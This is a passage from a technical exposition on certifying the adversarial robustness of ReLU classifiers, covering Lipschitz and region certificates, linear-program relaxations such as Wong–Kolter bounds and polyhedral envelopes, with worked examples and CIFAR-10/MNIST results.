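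Even within one network, a point with a smaller output margin can be farther from the decision boundary. In the small network with score $g=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+1$, the second class has the constant score 0, so the output margin is $|g|$. It is 2 at A, 1.1 at B and 1.2 at C. A fourth point, $D=(-5,-5)$, has a margin of 1 but is 5.5 away from the decision boundary, much farther than the other three.

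*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect on a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network has an output margin of 10.2 on the image, but this margin falls to zero within an $l_2$ distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 needs a margin of only 0.34 to certify a radius of about 0.24.

### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

A function $h$ is $L$-Lipschitz in the $l_p$ norm if $|h(x)-h(z)|\le L\|x-z\|_p$ for all $x$ and $z$. Let $h_s=f_c-f_s$ be the lead of the predicted class over a rival $s$, with Lipschitz constant $L_s$. The rival catches up at $x+\delta$ only if the lead falls from $h_s(x)$ to zero, which requires $\|\delta\|_p\ge h_s(x)/L_s$. Therefore

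$$r(x)\ \ge\ \min_{s\ne c}\ \frac{f_c(x)-f_s(x)}{L_s}.$$

For a ReLU network, the smallest valid $L_s$ is the largest value of $\|\nabla h_s\|_q$ over all linear regions. This value suffices because the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ passes through finitely many regions, and $h_s$ is affine in each. By Hölder's inequality, the change in $h_s$ within a region is at most the gradient's norm times the length of the line segment in that region. The segment lengths add up to $\|\delta\|_p$, so the total change is at most the largest gradient norm times $\|\delta\|_p$.

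In the small network, the steepest gradient is $(1,-2)$, with $l_2$ norm $\sqrt5$.

| Input | Output margin | Region certificate | Lipschitz certificate | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.537 | 0.632 |
| D | 1 | 5 | 0.447 | 5.5 |

The Lipschitz certificate is exact at A and B because the gradient stays at its steepest all the way to the nearest point of the decision boundary. At C, the certificate underestimates the distance because the path to the boundary starts in a quadrant with a gentler slope. At D, the score is constant up to a distance of 5, but the Lipschitz certificate is computed as if the slope were steepest from the start, so the region certificate is eleven times larger.

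Often only one constant $L$ is available for the whole vector of scores, in which case Brau, Piras and colleagues divide the output margin by $\sqrt[q]{2}\,L$, which is $\sqrt2\,L$ in $l_2$. The factor $\sqrt[q]{2}$ appears because the lead over $s$ is the inner product of the scores with a vector that has a 1 for $c$, a $-1$ for $s$ and zeros elsewhere. This version is simpler but can be weaker. For example, adding the same function to every score can increase $L$ without changing any of the leads.

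### Using only the gradients near the input

Hein and Andriushchenko limit the search for steep gradients to a ball around $x$. They prove that the class does not change within the distance

$$\alpha(x)=\max_{R>0}\ \min\Big\{\min_{s\neq c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_s(x)}{\max_{\|y-x\|_p\le R}\|\nabla f_c(y)-\nabla f_s(y)\|_q},\ R\Big\}.$$

The denominator is called the local cross-Lipschitz constant because it concerns the difference between two scores. The cap at $R$ is necessary because the gradients inside the ball do not limit how the scores change outside it. A larger $R$ raises the cap but may bring steeper gradients into the ball.

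Their theorem assumes continuously differentiable scores, which ReLU networks do not have. The straight-line argument extends the theorem to ReLU networks if the maximum is taken over the gradients of all regions that the interior of the ball meets. Two choices of $R$ then give certificates already derived. With $R=d_B$, the gradient is constant in the ball and the fraction equals $d_D$, so the result is the region certificate $\min(d_B,d_D)$. With $R$ large enough for the ball to reach every region, the result is the global Lipschitz certificate. The exact value of $\alpha$ is therefore at least as large as both. It is 5 at D and 0.537 at C. The value at C is no better than the global certificate because the steep quadrant begins only 0.1 away.

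Croce and colleagues regard the gradient norm at the input, which is the denominator of $d_D$, as an estimate of the local cross-Lipschitz constant. At C the estimate is 1, but the steepest slope on the way to the boundary is $\sqrt5$.

The hard part is computing the maximum over the ball. Hein and Andriushchenko bound it for networks with one hidden layer. If $u_r$ is the weight vector of hidden unit $r$, its pre-activation can change by at most $R\|u_r\|_2$ within an $l_2$ ball of radius $R$. This confines the derivative of the unit's activation function to an interval. The squared gradient norm is a sum over pairs of hidden units, and Hein and Andriushchenko bound each term separately. In principle the method extends to more layers, but computation grows rapidly because almost every path through the network needs separate treatment.

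In their experiments, they used 1,024 hidden units and a smooth approximation of the ReLU. Without regularization, the guarantee from the global Lipschitz constant averaged 69% of the local guarantee on MNIST and 22% on CIFAR-10. With dropout, which switches off random units during training, the CIFAR-10 figure was 13%. Their general explanation for such gaps is that an ideal robust classifier is almost constant over large areas and changes sharply between classes, so the sharp transitions alone determine its global constant.

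### Why the product of layer norms is rarely tight

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep ReLU network is NP-hard. The usual substitute is the product of the layers' constants, which is an upper bound because the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. The ReLU has constant 1, and a linear layer's constant in $l_2$ is its spectral norm. For the small network, the product is $1\cdot\sqrt5$, which equals the network's exact Lipschitz constant.

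In a deep network, the product of the layers' norms equals the Lipschitz constant only if some perturbation is stretched as much as possible by every layer. Each layer must map the direction it stretches most to the direction the next layer stretches most, and the ReLUs in between must not remove any of it. For example, if one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by $\frac13$, and the next layer does the reverse, together they leave non-negative inputs unchanged, but the product of their norms is 9. A stack of ten such pairs, with ReLUs between the layers, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the product bound is $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion.

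Random networks show a similar gap. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with $d$ inputs, $L$ hidden layers, zero biases and Gaussian weights of the size common at the start of training. If the layers are wide enough, the $\ell^2$ Lipschitz constant is of order $\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}$ with high probability, so it hardly grows with depth. The spectral norm of a wide square layer here is close to $2\sqrt2$, so the product of the norms grows roughly as $(2\sqrt2)^L$. The theorem does not cover trained networks.

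For a trained network with 110 layers, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives a product bound of $2.34\times10^{10}$ on the Lipschitz constant, at which an output margin of 10 certifies a radius of less than a billionth. Gradient ascent within 0.15 of the input found a local constant of only 235, but this cannot serve as a certificate because the search may have missed steeper places. Training with added noise reduced the local estimate to 27, which suggests a smoother network, but raised the product bound to $1.03\times10^{12}$.

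Dirksen and colleagues point to LipSDP for a tighter upper bound on the $l_2$ Lipschitz constant. It uses semidefinite programming (an extension of linear programming to matrices) and runs in polynomial time, but still requires a lot of computation.

### Training for a large margin

Large-margin training tries to increase the distance from the training points to the decision boundary. Elsayed and colleagues proposed a loss of this kind in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018). Since the true distance is too hard to compute, they replace the scores by their linear approximation at $x$ and use

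$$\frac{f_c(x)-f_s(x)}{\|\nabla f_c(x)-\nabla f_s(x)\|_q}.$$

The loss penalizes a training point if this estimate falls below a target. For a ReLU network, the smallest estimate over the rivals is exactly $d_D$. With a target of 1, point C would incur no penalty, although its true radius is only 0.632. The network can also avoid the penalty by becoming flat at the training points and staying steep right next to them. Croce and colleagues note that such losses do not directly optimize a robustness guarantee.

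Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama introduced in 2018, uses an upper bound $L$ on the network's Lipschitz constant instead of a gradient at one point. In $l_2$, a correctly classified input is certified at radius $\epsilon$ if its output margin exceeds $\sqrt2\,L\epsilon$. Training can therefore subtract $\sqrt2\,L\epsilon$ from the correct class's score before computing the loss, so that this score must exceed the others by at least that much. Rescaling the outputs does not help satisfy the inequality, because $L$ scales by the same factor as the margin. The same inequality certifies test inputs after a single forward pass.

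A later method, GloRo, adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's score plus $\sqrt2\,L\epsilon$. The top original class scores higher than the extra class exactly when the input is certified at $\epsilon$, so ordinary classification training on the enlarged set of classes rewards certified predictions.

### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the network. Many designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. No layer then amplifies a perturbation that another layer shrinks, so the linear layers add little slack to the product bound.

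Brau, Piras and colleagues distinguish three ways to enforce the constraint. A penalty during training pushes the weights towards orthogonality but usually does not make them exactly orthogonal, so the Lipschitz constant is only approximately 1. A parameterization computes the weights from free parameters by a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. For example, the matrix exponential of $\theta-\theta^\top$ is orthogonal for every square matrix $\theta$. Manifold optimization updates the weights only within the set of orthogonal matrices.

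ReLUs fit this scheme poorly. The function $|t|=\mathrm{ReLU}(t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$ has slope 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at zero, but its two linear layers each have spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of the norms is 2. Scaling both layers to norm 1 gives $|t|/2$, which halves the margin. Many 1-Lipschitz networks therefore use activations that preserve the length of their input vector, such as sorting pairs of values. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, also solves the problem, since $t-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=-|t|$. However, *LiST* (2026) argues that fixing the Lipschitz constant at 1 often limits what the network can express and prevents the large margins that certification needs.

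*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best $l_2$ certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 found in papers from 2025 and 2026. Its network replaces convolutions with orthogonal matrices and shifts of image features, and its activation takes the absolute value of some channels. The network is not piecewise affine because its final pooling step computes $l_2$ norms. The table compares it with BRONet, a 1-Lipschitz convolutional network from 2025. The last three columns give certified accuracy in percent at each radius. The extra data are synthetic images from a diffusion model.

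| Network | Parameters | Extra data | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

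At the smallest radius, 36/255 (about 0.14), the best result is 81.7%, or 73.2% without extra data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change of this size spread evenly across them shifts each value by less than one of the 255 steps of an 8-bit image. At 108/255, an older network called AOL certifies 49.0% without extra data, more than LipNeXt, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

These guarantees also depend on correct arithmetic. The power method, a common way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, $L$ is too small and the certified radius is too large. According to Brau, Piras and colleagues, a formal check by Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference implementation. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that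 radius than such a guarantee allows.

Even with exact arithmetic, a Lipschitz certificate usually underestimates the distance to the decision boundary. For two classes separated by the sign of a 1-Lipschitz score $F$, the certificate is $|F(x)|$. This is smaller than the distance wherever the score changes more slowly than the distance does. If $F$ is smooth and its gradient has length 1 around the boundary, $|F|$ equals the distance near the boundary. Signed distance classifiers aim for this property.

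### Estimating the distance along the gradient

For a network without a useful Lipschitz bound, one can follow the gradient from $x$ until the class changes. The length of this path, $t(x)$, is an upper bound on the distance $d(x)$ to the decision boundary, because the path ends on the boundary. In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) prove a bound on how far $t$ can exceed $d$ for inputs close to the boundary.

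They take a classifier with two classes and a smooth score $f$, and measure distance in $l_2$. For every angle $\alpha$ between 0 and 45 degrees there is a distance $\sigma$ such that

$$d(x)\ \le\ t(x)\ \le\ 2\cos(\alpha)\,d(x)\qquad\text{whenever } d(x)<\sigma.$$

The proof combines two facts about inputs near a smooth boundary. Let $p$ be the boundary point closest to $x$ and let $r=d(x)$. First, the gradient at $x$ deviates from the direction of the shortest path by less than $\alpha$. Second, the boundary near $p$ is almost flat. It lies between two parallel planes at distance $\beta r$ on either side of its tangent plane at $p$, with $\beta=\cos 2\alpha$. The far plane is $(1+\beta)r$ away from $x$, so a straight path that deviates by less than $\alpha$ reaches it after at most

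$$\frac{(1+\cos2\alpha)\,r}{\cos\alpha}=2\cos(\alpha)\,r.$$

By then the path has crossed the boundary.

The condition $d(x)<\sigma$ involves the unknown distance, but this does not make the result useless. Either $x$ is at least $\sigma$ away from the boundary, or the theorem applies. In both cases, with $\rho=2\cos\alpha$,

$$d(x)\ \ge\ \min\Big(\frac{t(x)}{\rho},\ \sigma\Big).$$

If the path never meets the boundary, then $d(x)\ge\sigma$. The method can therefore never certify more than $\sigma$, however far away the input is.

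The size of $\sigma$ depends on how strongly the score curves. Suppose that near the boundary the gradient's norm is at least $m$ and the norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is at most $H$. The bounds of Brau, Rossolini and colleagues then give

$$\sigma\ \ge\ \frac mH\,\min\Big(\frac{1-\cos\alpha}{2},\ 2\cos2\alpha\Big).$$

The right-hand side is largest at about 43 degrees, where $\rho\approx1.46$ and $\sigma$ is at least about $0.13\,m/H$. For an affine score, $H=0$ and there is no limit on the distance.

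A ReLU network violates the smoothness assumption because its gradient jumps at the edges of regions. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues suggest treating the network as an approximation of a smooth function. But the more closely the smooth function follows the kinks, the larger $H$ becomes, and the lower bound on $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero. A kink can also stop the path from reaching the decision boundary. At point C, for example, the score stops falling once the unit for $x_1$ switches off.

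With more than two classes, one can search along a separate gradient for each other class and keep the shortest path, or run a single, faster search on the margin over the current runner-up. Each search must find the *first* crossing, because a later one would make $t/\rho$ too large. The paper's bisection method shortens the search interval, which makes finding the first crossing more likely but does not guarantee it.

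Computing $\sigma$ exactly is impractical for a real network, so Brau, Rossolini and colleagues estimate it by comparing $t$ with the distances from a slower global search. In their tests, strong attacks find no adversarial example below the resulting bound, but the bound is no longer a certificate because $\sigma$ is only estimated.

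## What linear programs prove inside a region and over a ball

Inside one linear region, every condition in the robustness problem is linear, so a linear program can find the nearest adversarial input in that region. The distance to that input is an upper bound on the robustness radius. A certificate has to cover a whole ball, which usually meets many regions, so the ReLUs make the conditions nonlinear. A linear program can still cover the ball if linear inequalities replace the ReLUs.

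### Searching inside the input's own region

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, look for the nearest input in the region of $x$ that the network assigns to another class $s$. They take the runner-up at $x$ as $s$ and measure distance in $l_\infty$. In the notation of the earlier sections, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{z,\,\epsilon}\ \ &\epsilon\\ \text{subject to}\ \ &-\epsilon\le z_i-x_i\le\epsilon &&\text{for every input coordinate } i,\\ &\operatorname{sign}\big(f^{(l)}_j(x)\big)\big(\langle V^{(l)}_j,z\rangle+a^{(l)}_j\big)\ge0 &&\text{for every hidden unit},\\ &\langle V^{(L+1)}_s-V^{(L+1)}_k,z\rangle+a^{(L+1)}_s-a^{(L+1)}_k\ge0 &&\text{for every class } k\ne s.\end{aligned}$$

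The second line keeps $z$ in the region, and the third gives $s$ the highest score. Bastani and colleagues do not multiply the layers out. They keep a variable for each unit's output and link the layers by equations, which is equivalent. (The two ReLU cases in their printed formula for the region are swapped, so that a unit that is off would pass on its negative input.)

They solve the program in rounds. The first round uses only the equations, and each later round adds the inequalities that the previous solution violated. Once a solution satisfies all the inequalities, it is optimal for the full program, because adding constraints can never lower the minimum. On LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST, this cut the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

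Bastani and colleagues summarize the radii over a data set by two numbers, which they call adversarial frequency and adversarial severity:

$$\phi(\epsilon)=\Pr[r(x)\le\epsilon],\qquad \mu(\epsilon)=\mathbb E[\,r(x)\mid r(x)\le\epsilon\,].$$

The frequency is the share of inputs with a radius of at most $\epsilon$. The severity is the average radius among those inputs, so a smaller value is worse. The experiments set $\epsilon$ to 20 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale and use the program's optimum in place of $r(x)$.

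For a 23-layer CIFAR-10 network with 91.31% accuracy, the program found an adversarial image within the threshold for 61.5% of the test images (the frequency), and the average change needed was 2.82 steps per pixel (the severity). Further training on such images improved the frequency only to 59.6% and the severity only to 3.88.

On MNIST, they compared the program with an older attack based on the L-BFGS optimizer. LeNet's adversarial frequency was 1.32% by the attack's estimate and 7.15% by the program's. After two rounds of further training on the attack's adversarial images, the attack's estimate fell to 0.99% but the program's fell only to 6.97%, so the network had mostly become resistant to that one attack.

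### Why the answer is an upper bound

Any $z$ that satisfies the constraints lies in the region of $x$, where the network equals the affine function. The network therefore gives $s$ the highest score at $z$ (possibly tied), and the radius is at most the distance to $z$. A closer adversarial input may exist in another region or for a different class, but the program excludes both. Bastani and colleagues call this a convex restriction, in contrast to a relaxation. Removing candidates from a minimization can raise the minimum but cannot lower it, so the program may overestimate the radius, and the estimated frequency is a lower bound on the true one.

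In the small network with score $g=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+1$, the program has no solution at $C=(0.2,-0.1)$, because the score is at least 1 throughout the lower right quadrant. The true $l_\infty$ radius at C is 0.6. At $B=(0.5,0.2)$ the program returns the true radius, $1.1/3\approx0.367$, but does not prove that it is the true radius. The region itself guarantees robustness only up to the region distance, which is 0.2 at B and 0.1 at C.

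### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

A proof about a whole ball has to cover every region the ball intersects. A hidden unit with pre-activation $t$ has output $z=\max(0,t)$. If $t$ stays between known bounds $\ell$ and $u$ over the ball, the unit is stable when $\ell\ge0$, in which case $z=t$, or when $u\le0$, in which case $z=0$.

If $\ell<0<u$, the unit is unstable. Its graph then consists of two straight pieces, from $(\ell,0)$ to $(0,0)$ and from there to $(u,u)$. The smallest convex set that contains both pieces is the triangle with these three corners, and its sides give three inequalities:

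$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge t,\qquad z\le\frac{u\,(t-\ell)}{u-\ell}.$$

The last one is the line through $(\ell,0)$ and $(u,u)$. It is farthest above the ReLU at $t=0$, where the gap is $-u\ell/(u-\ell)$. For $\ell=-1$ and $u=1$, the gap is $\frac12$.

These inequalities are only for unstable units. *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2020) points out that if $\ell<u<0$, the three inequalities leave only the inputs with $t=\ell$. The program would then exclude almost the entire ball, so its result would not prove robustness over the ball.

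Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, build a linear program from these triangles. Let $t^{(k)}$ and $z^{(k)}$ be the pre-activations and outputs of layer $k$, with $z^{(0)}$ as the perturbed input. For each rival $s$, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}\min\ \ &t^{(L+1)}_c-t^{(L+1)}_s\\ \text{subject to}\ \ &\|z^{(0)}-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\\ &t^{(k)}=W^{(k)}z^{(k-1)}+b^{(k)} &&\text{for every layer } k,\\ &(t^{(k)}_j,z^{(k)}_j)\in T^{(k)}_j &&\text{for every hidden unit},\end{aligned}$$

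where $T^{(k)}_j$ is the triangle if the unit is unstable, and the line $z=t$ or $z=0$ if it is stable. Every real input in the ball satisfies these constraints, so the minimum is at most the smallest true lead of $c$ over $s$, and a positive minimum for every rival proves that the class cannot change. Here the program adds candidates to the minimization, so any error is on the safe side.

### Exact inside a region, and sometimes beyond it

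Suppose that the ball lies inside the linear region of $x$, so $\epsilon\le d_B$. Layer by layer, every pre-activation is then affine on the ball and keeps its sign, so its bounds are exact and no triangle remains. The program minimizes the region's own affine function over the ball, and the result is

$$f_c(x)-f_s(x)-\epsilon\,\|V^{(L+1)}_c-V^{(L+1)}_s\|_1 .$$

This is positive for every rival exactly when $\epsilon<d_D$, so the relaxation certifies every radius below $\min(d_B,d_D)$. A search over $\epsilon$ therefore yields a radius at least as large as the single-region certificate.

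At B it ends with more. For a radius $\epsilon$ between 0.2 and 0.5, the unit for $x_1$ stays on, while the unit for $x_2$ is unstable with $\ell=0.2-\epsilon$ and $u=0.2+\epsilon$. That unit has weight $-2$ in the score, so the minimum takes its output as large as possible. The largest output in the triangle is $u$, at the corner $(u,u)$, which is a point of the true graph. The program returns

$$(0.5-\epsilon)-2(0.2+\epsilon)+1=1.1-3\epsilon,$$

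which is positive up to $\epsilon\approx0.367$. The region certificate stops at 0.2, but the relaxation continues to the true radius.

The relaxation can also fail where nothing is wrong. Take a single input $x$ and a network with two identical hidden units whose contributions cancel:

$$s=0.4-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

The score is 0.4 everywhere. Over $[-1,1]$, both units are unstable and each gets its own triangle. At $x=0$, the program can set the first output to $\frac12$ and the second to 0, which gives $0.4-0.5+0=-0.1$. Each triangle is the smallest convex set that contains its unit's graph, so the error arises only because no constraint forces the two outputs to be equal. Even so, the relaxation certifies a radius of up to 0.8 around $x=0$, where the region certificate is 0 because the input lies on an edge.

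### The Wong–Kolter bound

The program has variables for every unit in the network, and Wong and Kolter consider it impractical to solve for every image and every rival class, so they use the dual program instead. Any feasible solution of the dual, even a suboptimal one, gives a lower bound on the minimum, and a single backward pass through the network produces a feasible solution.

The pass starts from the lead, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each output $z_j$ of an unstable unit by a line in $t_j$ that can only lower the lead:

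- If the weight on $z_j$ is negative, it uses the upper side of the triangle.
- If the weight is positive, it uses a line $\alpha_jt_j$ with $0\le\alpha_j\le1$. Every such line lies on or below the ReLU.

Stable units need no replacement beyond $z_j=t_j$ or $z_j=0$. Substituting $t=Wz+b$ then gives a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the input. The result is a vector $A_s$ and a constant $\beta_s$ such that, for every $z$ in the ball,

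$$f_c(z)-f_s(z)\ \ge\ \langle A_s,z\rangle+\beta_s\ \ge\ \langle A_s,x\rangle+\beta_s-\epsilon\,\|A_s\|_q .$$

The second step is Hölder's inequality, so the bound works for any $l_p$ ball.

The best choice of the $\alpha_j$ recovers the optimum of the linear program. Instead of optimizing the $\alpha_j$, Wong and Kolter set $\alpha_j=u_j/(u_j-\ell_j)$, which makes the upper and lower lines parallel. At B with $\epsilon=0.3$, the unstable unit has $\ell=-0.1$ and $u=0.5$, so its upper line is $\frac56(x_2+0.1)$. The linear bound on the score is then $x_1-\frac53x_2+\frac56$, which equals 1 at B. Subtracting $0.3\cdot\frac83$ gives 0.2, which is the score's exact minimum over the ball.

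The bounds $\ell$ and $u$ come from the same method, applied to each hidden unit, layer by layer. This step takes most of the computation because each unstable unit needs its own pass. Propagating an interval for each unit, as if all units varied independently, takes less computation but gives bounds that are far too loose. In a random network with four hidden layers of 100 units, the true range of one output over a small ball was 1.81 to 1.85. The linear relaxation came close to this range, while the intervals gave $-11.68$ to 13.47.

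Since the bound is differentiable, training can make it large. Wong and Kolter minimize the classification loss at the worst leads that the bound allows. The error from the bound was close to the error from an attack only for networks trained with the bound. Their convolutional MNIST network has a test error of 1.80%, and at an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.1 its robust test error lies between 4.11%, from the attack, and 5.82%, from the bound. With ordinary training, the same architecture had an error of 81.68% from the attack and 100% from the bound.

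In *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) run the backward pass with the same parallel lines inside a cryptographic protocol, so that the owner of a network and the owner of an image can compute a certificate without showing each other the weights or the image. They warn that numerical errors grow during the recursion and can flip the sign of a bound near zero, which would produce a certificate that the exact bound does not support.

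### A linear envelope over a chosen ball

If the Wong–Kolter bound at radius $\epsilon$ is negative, it certifies nothing at that radius, and one has to try a smaller ball. Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019), in *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, get a partial certificate from the same computation. The inequality $\langle A_s,z\rangle+\beta_s\ge0$ defines a half-space for each rival. Within the ball, the intersection of these half-spaces, the polyhedral envelope, contains no adversarial input. The certified radius is

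$$\min\Big\{\epsilon,\ \min_{s\neq c}\ \max\Big(0,\ \frac{\langle A_s,x\rangle+\beta_s}{\|A_s\|_q}\Big)\Big\}.$$

This has the same form as $\min(d_B,d_D)$. The region certificate uses an affine function that equals the network, but the network's weights determine how far the equality holds. The envelope certificate uses an affine lower bound on the lead, which holds over a ball of any chosen size, though a larger ball makes more units unstable and the bound looser.

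At B with $\epsilon=0.4$, the linear bound on the score is $x_1-1.5x_2+0.7$. It equals 0.9 at B, and the Wong–Kolter test fails because $0.9-0.4\cdot2.5=-0.1$. The envelope still certifies $0.9/2.5=0.36$, just short of the true radius of 0.367. (Liu and colleagues state that the distance to the hyperplanes always falls as $\epsilon$ grows. At B it first rises from 0.367 to 0.375 between $\epsilon=0.2$ and $\epsilon=0.3$, which is harmless because $\epsilon$ caps the certificate.)

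Partial certificates speed up the search for the best $\epsilon$. When a test at 0.4 fails, ordinary bisection only rules out larger values, whereas the envelope also lets the search skip everything below 0.36. Liu and colleagues report that this cuts running time by about 25% for fully connected networks and 10% for convolutional ones.

They also train with the envelope, following the idea behind the MMR penalty of Croce and colleagues. Let $\tilde d_s$ be the signed distance from $x$ to the hyperplane for rival $s$, negative if $x$ is on the wrong side. The penalty adds up the $T$ smallest distances:

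$$\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{T}\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{\tilde d_{s_i}}{\tau}\Big).$$

Liu and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1.5 times the target radius, and a hyperplane farther away than $\tau$ adds nothing to the penalty. To save computation, they apply the penalty to a random part of each training batch. Wong and Kolter's loss keeps penalizing inputs that are already safe, and Liu and colleagues attribute its higher clean error to this.

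The table compares the two training methods at fixed $l_\infty$ radii. The envelope rows use a fast, looser way to compute the linear bounds and add adversarial training. All figures are test errors in percent. The last two columns count an input as an error unless the linear bound, or a complete verifier based on mixed integer programming, proves it robust.

| Data set, network, radius | Training | Clean | Linear bound | Complete verifier |
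|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer, 0.1 | Wong–Kolter | 2.26 | 12.91 | 10.90 |
| | Envelope | 1.54 | 13.96 | 8.48 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 0.1 | Wong–Kolter | 1.21 | 4.44 | 4.40 |
| | Envelope | 0.48 | 4.61 | 1.47 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 2/255 | Wong–Kolter | 39.27 | 53.81 | 48.00 |
| | Envelope | 26.66 | 57.72 | 47.87 |

The envelope networks are more accurate on clean images in every case, but their advantage in robustness appears only with the complete verifier. With the linear bound alone, the Wong–Kolter networks have the lower certified error on all three. A user who can't run complete verification would get better guarantees from Wong–Kolter training but would lose clean accuracy, by a large amount on CIFAR-10.

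Envelope training also stops outperforming other methods at large radii. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, a competing method that uses plain intervals for the hidden layers had a robust error of 18.58%, compared with 20.12% for the better of two envelope networks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to more units being unstable in a large ball, which loosens the linear bounds, and to the training loss becoming harder to minimize.

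### Splitting the ball along ReLU hyperplanes

A failed proof can also be repaired without retraining the network or shrinking the ball. Anderson and colleagues split the set of inputs into parts, solve the relaxed program on each, and keep the worst result. This is valid because the true worst input lies in one of the parts.

Splitting never makes the bound worse. On each part, every pre-activation has a range $[\ell',u']$ inside the old range $[\ell,u]$. The new triangle is the smallest convex set containing a shorter piece of the same graph, so it lies inside the old triangle.

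The most useful cuts follow the hyperplanes where units switch. A cut along $t_j=0$ adds one linear constraint to each of the two resulting programs and makes unit $j$ stable in both. For the score $s=0.4-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, a cut at $x=0$ makes both units stable on each side. The program then returns the exact value, 0.4, on both $[-1,0]$ and $[0,1]$.

Anderson and colleagues prove that, for a network with one layer of $n$ ReLUs, cutting along all $n$ hyperplanes always removes the entire error. Each part then lies in a single linear region, where the relaxation is exact. This can take $2^n$ programs, so they ask which single cut is best. Let $a_j$ be the weight of unit $j$ in the lead. The program's minimum falls short of the true minimum by at most

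$$\sum_{j\ \text{unstable}}\max(0,-a_j)\,\frac{-u_j\ell_j}{u_j-\ell_j}.$$

Each term in the sum is the largest gap in one triangle, multiplied by the unit's weight. Units with positive weight add nothing because the program pushes their outputs down towards the ReLU's true value. Anderson and colleagues assume that one input solves both the relaxed and the true problem, but the bound holds without this assumption. The true minimum is at most the true lead at the input that solves the relaxed program, and at that input the true and relaxed leads differ by at most the sum.

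Their rule cuts along the unit with the largest term. The two cancelling units have terms 0.5 and 0, and the relaxation error is exactly 0.5. But the rule minimizes a worst-case bound on the error, not the error itself. At B with $\epsilon=0.4$, the unstable unit's term is 0.3, yet the relaxation is already exact and a cut gains nothing. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2021) also notes that splitting along a direction with little influence on the objective is a poor choice.

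Anderson and colleagues experimented on a tiny network, with four inputs and three ReLUs, trained on the Iris flower data. They tried to certify ten inputs. The cut that the rule selects certified all ten, while the unsplit program and the two other possible cuts each certified none. The average time rose from 0.26 to 0.48 seconds. With only three ReLUs, at most eight programs would have settled each case exactly.

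## Stable neurons and the cost of exact verification

A network with thousands of ReLUs instead of three has too many combinations of on and off units to check if every unit can switch. But most units of a robustly trained network cannot switch within a small ball of inputs, so a verifier only has to consider both cases for the units that can.

### When a ball fits inside one region

A ball around $x$ lies inside the linear region of $x$ exactly when every hidden unit is stable over the ball, because the $N$ conditions that define the region require each unit's pre-activation to keep the sign it has at $x$. The largest such ball has radius $d_B$, so any larger ball around $x$ has at least one unstable unit.

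If $k$ units are unstable over a ball, the other $N-k$ entries of the activation pattern cannot change, so at most $2^k$ patterns occur in the ball. Solving one linear program per pattern would determine whether the ball contains an adversarial input. This would take up to 1,024 programs for $k=10$ and up to about $10^{30}$ for $k=100$.

The $2^k$ bound is often far too pessimistic. In the score $s=0.4-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, both units are unstable over $[-1,1]$, but they always switch together, so only two of the four patterns occur. More importantly, a verifier does not have to check the patterns one at a time. The triangle relaxation covers all of them in a single program, and its error comes only from the unstable units. If few units are unstable, or if they have little effect on the output, the relaxed minimum may already be positive.

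The small network with score $g=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+1$ illustrates this at $C=(0.2,-0.1)$. The $l_\infty$ ball of radius 0.5 around $C$ meets all four quadrants, so neither unit is stable, and the region certificate covers only radius 0.1. The relaxed program sets the first unit's output to its minimum, 0, and the second's to its maximum, 0.4, which gives a lower bound of $0-2\cdot0.4+1=0.2$ on the score. Because this bound is positive, a single program proves the whole ball safe, even though the ball extends far outside the region of $C$.

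### A binary variable for each unstable ReLU

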